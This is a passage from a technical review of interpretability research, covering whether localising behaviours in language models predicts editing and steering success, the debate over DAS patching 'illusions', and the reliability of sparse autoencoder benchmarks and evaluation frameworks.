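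This agrees with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but it suggests that the problem is ranking components by their effect on the answer, not localisation itself. The studies also differ in that Hase and colleagues tried to predict editing success for individual facts, while Guo and colleagues used shared locations for whole groups of facts. A set of layers can be a good place to edit facts in general even if the model stores a particular fact elsewhere. Finding the lookup stage also required an account, worked out by hand, of how the model recalls facts, so the method may be hard to apply to behaviours that are less well understood.

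### Location and overlap in unlearning

Unlearning provides further evidence that location can matter. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues deliberately put email addresses in known locations, and the method given those locations erased the addresses most thoroughly. But facts in ordinary models may not be so separate from everything else.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied this overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of the training, articles on biology could change only a small group of weights, and the researchers switched that group off for some of the other articles. The longer they did this, the less the models' activations for biology resembled those for other subjects.

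The researchers then used three standard methods to make the models forget biology, without giving the methods any information about the special weights. With two of the methods, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model for the same amount of biology forgotten. With the third, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as those models, and the difference was uncertain.

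Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to reduced overlap but acknowledge that their training could have changed other properties too. The training procedure was originally designed to confine knowledge to particular weights, so the models with less overlap probably also stored biology in a smaller part of the network, which could also explain the result. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that the same unlearning method can do much more damage in one model than in another, even when both learned from the same articles.

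### The same procedure in five models

Models can also respond differently to the same steering. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. Such errors are useful for comparing localisation with control because each occurs at one known position in the text.

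The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models, covering determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the model most favoured the sign it wrote. This layer was in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. They then chose the layers that contributed most to the decision and subtracted a direction associated with minus signs.

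| Model | Determinant errors peaking in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs flipped, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Most of these flip rates combine the cases used to design the experiment with new ones. On new cases alone, the rates ranged from 4% to 93%, although the 93% is only 13 out of 14. Random directions of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923.

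Agarwal and colleagues registered their predictions before scoring the new cases, and 23 of 29 came true, including the one that Phi would resist. They had already studied 1,000 cases from the same models, so their success is good evidence that the pattern is stable. It doesn't show that they could have predicted Phi's resistance from the location alone.

The first column is also a rather weak measure of localisation, since a quarter of an 80-layer model is 20 layers. Correct signs and signs in simple subtractions mostly peaked late too, so the percentage mainly describes when models commit to a sign, not how precisely the parts responsible have been found. But the study shows that one procedure for choosing layers and a direction can produce usable steering in four models and fail in a fifth model.

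### Redundancy and compensation

Redundancy seems to be one reason Phi is hard to steer. Its preference for the written sign is spread over about 15 late layers, and in determinant errors the written sign led the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits. Even when the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each case, they flipped only about half of the signs.

Yet ablating the 15 layers that contributed most reduced Phi's lead by only 1.34 logits, much less than we would expect if those layers alone had been responsible. Other layers must also have supported the sign, or later layers compensated for what the ablation removed. Because of such compensation, often called self-repair, a component can contribute to a behaviour and still be a poor place to change it.

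The other models had some redundancy too. Removing the sign direction from a single layer usually made little difference, but removing it from the five chosen layers together reduced Llama's lead by 4.25 logits for determinants and 7.09 for integration. In Qwen, two late layers push towards minus whichever sign the model is writing, and a layer between them pushes towards plus, most strongly when Qwen ends up writing plus. To predict the effect of changing any of these layers, we need to know what the others do.

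Agarwal and colleagues propose that layers with a fixed preference for minus are easy to steer, while layers that amplify a choice the model has already made are hard to steer. Their results don't fit the proposal well. Llama has their clearest example of an amplifying layer and Qwen has their clearest examples of fixed preference, but Llama was easier to steer on both tasks.

Successful steering didn't necessarily repair the model either. In Llama, subtracting the same direction changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction was for minus signs rather than mistakes. Someone who wanted more accurate determinants would need to locate what makes the model choose the wrong sign. The results also apply only to one sign in a replayed solution, because strongly steered models often failed to complete a full solution with a usable answer.

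### Information that does not reach the answer

AxBench found that methods with similar detection scores could differ greatly in how well they steered a model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) investigated a gap between detection and control in Gemma-2-2B, which often invents answers to questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate invented places and people from real ones (AUROC 1.000 on 100 questions), but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

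The researchers compared two directions built from Gemma's output weights, one for detecting an invented name and one for refusing to answer. The detection direction favours cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones, and the refusal direction favours words such as "cannot". The angle between them was about 83 degrees (a cosine of 0.12). A second detection direction, the difference between average activations for invented and real names, was also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Adding this second detection direction made Gemma refuse less often.

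The first detection direction, like h2 in the toy network, seemed to matter little to the output. When Galeone and colleagues removed it from the activations in a late layer, Gemma's predicted next word hardly changed. Its prediction there depended much more on a tendency to repeat the name from the question.

Sometimes a direction that detects a behaviour can also control it. Gemma normally puts code-block markers around JSON it writes. A single direction showed whether it was about to do so, and adding that direction stopped it on every test question.

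The 83-degree angle should be interpreted cautiously. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's activations, two random directions are typically about 89 degrees apart. Two directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly were also 83 degrees apart, so there is no single "detection direction" to use for comparison. The first of these two directions also steered the model somewhat, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%. A small Llama model with a similar angle refused every question about an invented name without any steering. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

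They also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. But this test did not compare the rotated direction with the original. In an earlier test on 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced only one more refusal than the original, so the rotation itself may have added little.

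### The right place but the wrong change

An intervention can also fail because it is too crude for the location it targets. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) used an existing model with 25.7 million parameters, built to answer artificial questions about cause and effect. In difficult cases, the correlation in the evidence is opposite in direction to the true effect. The model tends to follow the correlation, although a probe can read the causal structure from its activations.

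Xun first copied activations from matching runs in which the model didn't follow the correlation, and inserted them at the positions that hold the evidence, in two of the eight layers. This moved the answers 89% as far as blanking out the evidence did. By the usual standard of activation patching, the localisation was successful.

Adding a direction at the same place worked much less well. Xun measured how strongly the answers were pulled towards the correlation and aimed to reduce this from 0.382 to at most 0.08. The direction reduced it to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength. Calculating a new direction for each question made almost no difference.

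The paper concludes that no linear direction at this location would be enough. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it tried only two ways of building a direction and a few strengths, and the pull was still falling at full strength. One plausible reason that steering did less than patching is that patching replaces the whole activation at each position, while these directions add the same average change to every position. Patching could therefore succeed where a simple steering vector can't supply all the necessary detail.

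Xun had also built a detector to signal when to intervene. It passed its first tests, but then responded to about 7% of answers that didn't need help and to none of the 2,400 that did, so even a good steering direction would not have helped.

A similar problem affects features whose meaning seems obvious. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. They edited images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded how each feature responded. They then amplified the most responsive features one at a time to see whether the model planned more braking.

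If a feature becomes more active at a red light, we might expect amplifying it to make the car brake. The direction of the change in braking matched the feature's response to the image in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe this as a consistent positive relationship, but acknowledge that some features respond to the scene without affecting braking. A single feature's response to an image would therefore be a poor guide to how changing that feature affects braking. The tests also measured only planned paths, which were not carried out by a car or in a simulation, and flaws in the edited images could have affected the features.

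### Trying a small change first

A more direct way to test whether a place is suitable for changing a behaviour is to make a small change there. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared this with predictions made without intervening. For each of 3,000 questions from nine public datasets, they built several directions meant to shift a small Qwen model towards or away from the correct answer. They counted an effect only if it was larger than 95% of those from random directions. They also checked for damage to related knowledge and general abilities.

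They then trained predictors of what would happen at higher strengths. The simplest used the model's original preferences and basic information about the question and method. Another added static localisation measures, such as how well a direction separated activations for correct and incorrect statements. The last also used the effects of a weak trial, run at 20% to 40% of the strengths to be predicted. The table gives the AUROC for each on 500 questions.

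| Outcome at higher strength | Basic information | With static localisation added | With the weak trial also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.798 |
| Intended change without damage | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.783 |
| Damage to related knowledge | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Damage to general abilities | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.822 |

Static localisation added almost nothing to the predictions, while the weak trial improved them a lot, especially for damage. The same pattern appeared in two other small models. The weak trial's advantage isn't very surprising, because it pushes the model in the same direction as the stronger intervention. None of the static measures came from ablating or patching a component, so they were closer to detection than to causal localisation, and the comparison doesn't show whether patching would have predicted the results better.

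The trial still has practical value. Jing and colleagues used the predictions to choose a strength for each intervention or to leave the model alone. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced damage to related knowledge on 100 new questions from 6.0% to 1.8% when weakening an answer and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. Their method needed fewer than three measurements per intervention instead of 26. But only the attempts to weaken answers did significantly better than no intervention.

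These experiments measured the model's preference between two given answers, and changing that preference didn't reliably correct the text it wrote. The predictions also transferred only weakly to ROME edits, so even a successful steering trial is limited evidence about which weights to change.

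## Does changing a behaviour show where it is, or explain it?

Even if localisation is a poor guide to editing, a successful edit might still be evidence of location. For example, if changing a few attention heads makes a model more truthful, researchers might infer that the model represents truthfulness in those heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe this reasoning as common in interpretability research. Researchers pick a location using a rule of thumb, record the activations there and edit them. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count that as support for their choice of location.

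### Random heads with a better edit

Wang and Veitch tested this inference on an existing method for making Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, more truthful. The method uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, and works like this:

1. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, train a probe to tell truthful answers from false ones.
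2. Choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each chosen head, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on truthful ones.
4. Add this direction to the head's activation, at a chosen strength, while the model writes its answer.

Language models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the score is the product of the two averages. Without the informativeness rating, a model could score well by declining to answer anything.

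The 16 chosen heads scored much higher than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edit. If a head's activations barely distinguish truthful answers from false ones, the direction calculated from them may be mostly noise. The edit would then fail at that head even if a better edit could succeed.

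Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, using a technique for aligning models with people's preferences. Training made truthful answers more likely relative to false ones, up to a limit. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) × W b

to the model's running total. Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that passes those outputs on, and a and b are learned lists of numbers. Setting b to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads confines the edit to them.

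Training edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. But random sets of heads often did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless before. The researchers also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe. If that share held for the whole model, about 200 heads would each look like the place where Alpaca represents truthfulness.

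Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer through the term a · o, so the edit is less confined than it sounds. Location also made some difference, since the other 19 heads did not match full fine-tuning. The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which are based on the probabilities of given answers rather than on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" but don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

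### Why the strength of the edit matters

Suppose a network's output is 3a + b. Adding 1 to a raises the output by 3, while adding 1 to b raises it by 1, so a seems more important. But if we can choose the size of each change, we can also raise the output by 3 by adding 3 to b. The first test compares the effects of adding 1 to each component, and the second shows only that both components affect the output. Neither shows how much a and b contribute on ordinary inputs.

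A weak edit can fail at a place where a better one might have worked. Success with a strong edit is also hard to interpret, because the behaviour may have come from the edit's training. Wang and Veitch trained their edits on 6,560 pairs of answers, so the edits could have learned what makes an answer truthful and used the heads only as a route to the output. Flexible mappings have a similar problem, because they could do an addition themselves and use the network only to print the answer.

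Success with a simple edit is more informative than success with a heavily trained one, but only if the simple edit was not at a disadvantage at other locations. In the original method it was, because the procedure for finding directions was likely to produce better ones at the heads the probes had selected.

### Activating an unused pathway

Methods such as DAS patch only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can change the model's behaviour through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. This can happen even though the new values come from another real input, which makes patching seem safer than adding a learned direction.

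In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a two-dimensional version. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is (0, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the other input. The output equals the second number, so the first has no effect on it.

Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), so the output stays at 0. Now suppose we copy only the part along the diagonal, d = (1/√2, 1/√2):

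1. The difference between the activations is (1, 0).
2. Its length along the diagonal is (1, 0) · d = 1/√2.
3. Adding that much of d to the base activation gives (1/√2) × d = (1/2, 1/2).
4. The output is now 1/2.

The diagonal combines a direction that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output with one that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference between inputs in the first direction to change the second, which changes the output. In the toy network with three components, patching along an equal mixture of h2 and h3 produces exactly the output that the other input would have given.

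Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the names task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name occupies, and later heads use this signal to choose the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Yet DAS found a direction in that MLP's activations that weakened the model's preference for the right name. The researchers measured the effect as

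decrease = 1 − (preference after patching ÷ preference before),

where the preference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A value above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer.

| Part copied | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
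| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the part that the relevant later heads can't read made little difference. An MLP of this kind has 3,072 internal values but passes only 768 to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect by themselves. The researchers also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

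This may explain why ROME could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer in a layer that didn't store the original fact.

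### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these cases as normal for representations spread over many units.

Wu and colleagues argue that a correct direction can fail if we remove its disconnected part. In the toy network, h1 carries the input to the output, but part of the h1 direction is disconnected because a rise in h1 can cancel out a fall in h3. When x = 1, patching along h1 from an input of 5 changes the output to 5. They calculate that the output would be only 1.8 if we removed the disconnected part first.

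That figure depends on using a shortened direction. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and if we stretch the remaining part to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading mixture of h2 and h3 then passes too, because the network has only one output and so both directions leave the same remainder. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

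Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that a preference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three components with effects of this size could together change it.

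The reply is more convincing about the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction might make the model return the second fact's answer without representing anything more general. This objection doesn't apply to the names task, where the test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

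Alternatively, the MLP may contain information about the names in two parts that cancel out. In the two-number example, copying along the other diagonal changes the output by −1/2, which offsets the first diagonal's effect. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out in any particular case, but they consider it unlikely in general because such pairs should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate.

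The two groups agree more about location than about the word "illusion". In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues changed the answer 70% of the time with a direction in the residual stream and 4% of the time with one in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying along a learned direction can also exaggerate a real effect. In the two-number example, suppose the output is instead the sum of both numbers. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. But copying along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds about (0.854, 0.354), which changes the output by 1.207. Copying only the rest of the difference would change it by −0.207.

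Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. DAS usually learns to make the target answer as likely as possible, so it favours parts with exaggerated effects.

Researchers compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 sites in six small language models, where a site is one region of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In a film review, for example, copying the whole activation at one verb produced 9% of the change caused by switching the entire input, while copying only the direction DAS learned produced 86%. When the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of its extra effect disappeared.

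This comparison measures the size of an effect but doesn't show whether the direction is the right one. In the toy network, the misleading mixture of h2 and h3 would pass because it has exactly the same effect as copying everything. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would exceed the limit, although Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the model uses that direction.

### A handle on behaviour

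Steering raises the same problem in a more general form. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to distinguish the claims that researchers make. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions at each level might be:

- **Association:** Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
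- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** On a particular prompt where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that could imply more than the methods showed. They describe these as potential gaps because words such as "encodes" can have a weaker or stronger meaning.

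In the steering example, a model becomes more polite or more likely to refuse as researchers change the strength of a steering vector v. This shows that v can be used to control the behaviour under the conditions tested. Researchers often then say that the model represents the concept, which implies that v corresponds to a variable the model itself uses. But v might mix several concepts, be only one of many vectors that work, or rely on a shortcut that works on the test prompts.

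Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector transfers to other data, acts specifically on the concept, and combines properly with the model's other computations. For example, a politeness vector made from emails should also make replies in customer-service chats more polite, without changing the advice given. Combining it with a vector for French should produce polite French.

Even this would not show that the model normally uses the vector. In the toy network, h3 would satisfy all three requirements, although it plays no part in processing real inputs. To conclude that a model uses a concept, we also need evidence from ordinary runs that the activation varies with the concept and that removing this variation changes the output.

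### Checks that would strengthen the inference

An edit at a chosen location should be compared with edits at several random locations, using the same training data, objective and number of components. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, 19 of the 24 single heads failed to match full fine-tuning, so a comparison with just one would probably have made the chosen location look special. Setting the same limit on the size of every edit would also help show whether the chosen location needs a smaller change.

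Interventions should also keep activations close to values that occur naturally. Before interpreting a learned direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of copying the whole activation at the same site, both alone and together with another region of the sentence. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the excess is not extra evidence for the site. If copying the whole activation has no detectable effect, an effect from the direction is not evidence that the network uses the site. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where information from earlier layers has fewer ways to bypass the intervention.

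Activations copied from real runs can still form an unnatural combination. In one model, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied whole activations at two words and got about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input. The model would never normally combine the copied activations with those at the other words.

A successful patch shows at most that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, not that the component is necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity on a particular prompt as a counterfactual claim, which requires specifying what stays fixed. Researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with the component ablated, which has no equivalent in a medical trial, but the result still depends on the replacement value and on whether other components compensate. Necessity matters especially for monitoring, because an auditor who watches a few heads to detect false answers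 needs to know that the model can't produce such answers without those heads.

Finally, the change should be specific. An edit that disrupts the model's predictions on many unrelated tasks may have altered the target behaviour through general damage. Wang and Veitch checked informativeness and also measured how far an edit changed the model's probabilities for the next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

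D = Σ p log(p ÷ q),

where p and q are a word's probabilities after and before the edit, and the sum covers all possible next words. D is zero if nothing changes. But a specific effect is not enough to establish location either. The trained edits at random heads made Alpaca more truthful while keeping its answers informative, so a test of informativeness alone would not have exposed them.

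## Choosing tests by purpose, and the case for general tests

Running all these checks takes time, so researchers often rely on a proxy score, an easily measured number used in place of the outcome that matters. A proxy is worth using if it ranks methods in roughly the same order as the outcome does. SAEs are a good test case for this because researchers have scored hundreds of them in several ways.

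### How well the usual scores predict the rest

Developers usually judge an SAE by sparsity, which is the average number of features active at once, and by how well it reconstructs activations. One common measure of reconstruction is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_original),

where L is the model's error in predicting the next word when it runs with zeros, with the SAE's version of the activation, or with the original. If the three errors are 10, 2.4 and 2, the SAE recovers 7.6 ÷ 8, or 95%.

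*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could score perfectly on both measures by giving every activation its own feature. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the features would be no easier to understand than the activations.

Training an SAE to be sparse can also distort its features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one feature for "pig" and one for "mammal" has to activate both when a text mentions pigs. It can activate just one if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Because of this effect, called feature absorption, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of the words that start with S.

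Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. These were reconstruction, absorption, the accuracy of automatic labels, how well single features detect given concepts, RAVEL's test of changing one attribute, unlearning, and two tests that remove features from a classifier's input.

One of the removal tests is spurious correlation removal (SCR). The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. They then remove the few SAE features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on biographies where gender is no longer a clue:

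SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is 0.5.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to the best design. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features from broad to specific, came fifth out of seven on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. Yet they were best on five of the eight scores in the usual range of sparsity, leading by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Reconstruction was a better guide to the worst design. ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, came last on reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and both removal tests.

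Larger SAEs show the same conflict. Increasing their size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and label scores, but made absorption worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka) and lowered SCR for most. A developer who measured only reconstruction would have missed both problems.

The best level of sparsity also depended on the task. Fewer active features often made an SAE easier for people to understand, while more improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores.

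### The practical scores are proxies too

Removing gender from a biography classifier is closer to a real use than reconstructing activations, but it is still a stand-in for other uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on the original SAEBench, audited six of its measures.

For one part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. Chanin also built an ideal SAE directly from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the ideal one. The correlation between SCR and the match to the true features was +0.65 when the test removed 10 features, but −0.64 when it removed 500.

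The other removal test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), checks whether removing the features for one category harms only that category's classifier. With 10 features removed, TPP's correlation with the same measure was −0.03. Chanin followed real SAEs through training and found that, when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training continued, so the SAEs scored higher before they had learned anything.

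This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five scores on which they led. They also showed no SCR advantage in Pythia-160M. Their leads on RAVEL, absorption and single-feature detection don't depend on the two faulty scores, although Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure.

Different scores also often disagreed. The rank correlation between scores was 0.44 across four SAEs that differed a lot, and 0.08 across four close variants of the Matryoshka design. On many scores, a different variant came first in each of three training runs. New designs often differ from old ones by similarly small changes, so a comparison based on a single run could easily favour one design by luck. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more clearly than any practical score did, which may help explain why researchers keep using it. It measures reconstruction precisely,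 but the earlier results show that reconstruction can be a poor guide to how well an SAE serves other uses.

The link between understanding and control was also weak. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how interpretable SAEs were with how well they steered a model and found a Kendall's τ of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the two scores put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and sometimes reversed when more features were active.

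A high label score doesn't require a trained model. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights scored only slightly lower on automatic labels than SAEs trained on the trained model. They caution that SAEBench was designed to compare SAEs for the same model, so this comparison is rough.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating which conclusion a benchmark score is meant to support and the conditions under which that conclusion follows. For example, someone might argue that an SAE reconstructs activations well, so its features match the model's concepts, so removing a feature removes a concept, so a company should use the SAE to remove a bias. Each inference needs its own evidence, and a reconstruction score is evidence only for the first claim, that the SAE reconstructs activations well.

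### Five dimensions for every method

Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five dimensions, partly to address the utility ambiguity that makes current scores hard to compare. Several of their formulas use the effect of an intervention on an input x,

s(x) = M before the intervention − M after it,

where M measures the behaviour. The table gives one of their example scores for each dimension.

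| Dimension | Question | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the importance score for x and s(x) |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which the size of s(x) reaches a chosen threshold |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | (Highest result − lowest result) ÷ average result, over reasonable settings |
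| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Specificity: size of the effect on the target ÷ total size of the effects on the target and control behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand and benefit from the explanation? | Share of errors people fix with the explanation − share they fix without it |

The specificity score doesn't reflect the overall size of a component's effects. If ablating a component changes refusals by 3 points, politeness by 0.5 and answer length by 0.5, its specificity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A component with effects 100 times smaller has the same specificity but hardly matters. The completeness score ignores the sign of the effect, so a component that increases refusals on half the prompts and reduces them on the rest could get the maximum score even if its average effect is zero.

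The priorities vary by method. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether retraining produces the same features and whether different people and models describe them consistently. A circuit should account for the behaviour on many inputs, including reworded ones. For probes, they recommend comparing the probe's importance scores with the effects of interventions, and searching the training examples for confounding factors. Steering vectors should be tested at several strengths and checked for side effects.

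Whatever the method, they want researchers to define the behaviour and the criteria for success first, then choose baselines such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes. Researchers should report results on all five dimensions, including failures, so that they can't select only the favourable ones.

Barez and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They acknowledge that their formulas aren't the only correct ones and that their thresholds may be arbitrary. Running every test may also take too many resources, especially the studies with people. A method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

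Reporting all five dimensions is sensible, but they also claim that a strong method should do well on all of them, which asks too much for some purposes. A deception monitor can be valuable even if nobody can turn its warnings into an explanation. The framework also counts successful steering as evidence of causal validity and lists AxBench among the benchmarks for it, but steering can work through an unused component, like h3 in the toy network. Someone who wants to know where a behaviour comes from should therefore check the necessity and sufficiency results as well as the causal validity score.

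### Starting from the decision

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, start from what a finding enables someone to do. They call a study actionable if its insights guide decisions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as fewer errors or safer deployment. The tests then depend on the decision:

- **Changing what a model outputs.** Researchers should compare the method with prompting or fine-tuning. They should also check that the explanation names the right components, that the finding carries over to other settings, and that unrelated behaviour stays the same.
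- **Deciding how to use a model.** Researchers should measure whether people do their own task better with the explanation, whether they understand it, and whether similar cases produce similar explanations.
- **Shaping policy or future practice.** An explanation should help regulators or safety teams do something useful, such as audit a model at lower cost, without needing specialist knowledge.

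Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They also want researchers to name who would use the result. A radiologist may need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a developer can do little with the statement that two layers interact.

In one of their examples of success, from robotics, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. The researchers achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. The evidence is the robot's performance, which people can assess without first agreeing on what counts as a good explanation.

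### Starting from the claim

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible across runs and outside the original data, and it should predict what happens in new conditions.

Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine word for "doctor". A neuron that promotes the masculine word is active on this sentence. If every doctor in the original data is a man and every man is a doctor, "the neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well. Only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about a male nurse and a female doctor would separate the two explanations, because the neuron would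 be active only for the female doctor if it responds to doctors, and only for the male nurse if it responds to men.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their conditions, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (which predict through concepts chosen by people) | Yes | Maybe | No |
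| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They also treat falsifiability as a property of methods, when it is mainly a property of claims. For example, "this SAE feature helps the model understand medicine" would be hard to refute, but "ablating this feature will make the model use the masculine word for doctors less often" is easy to test.

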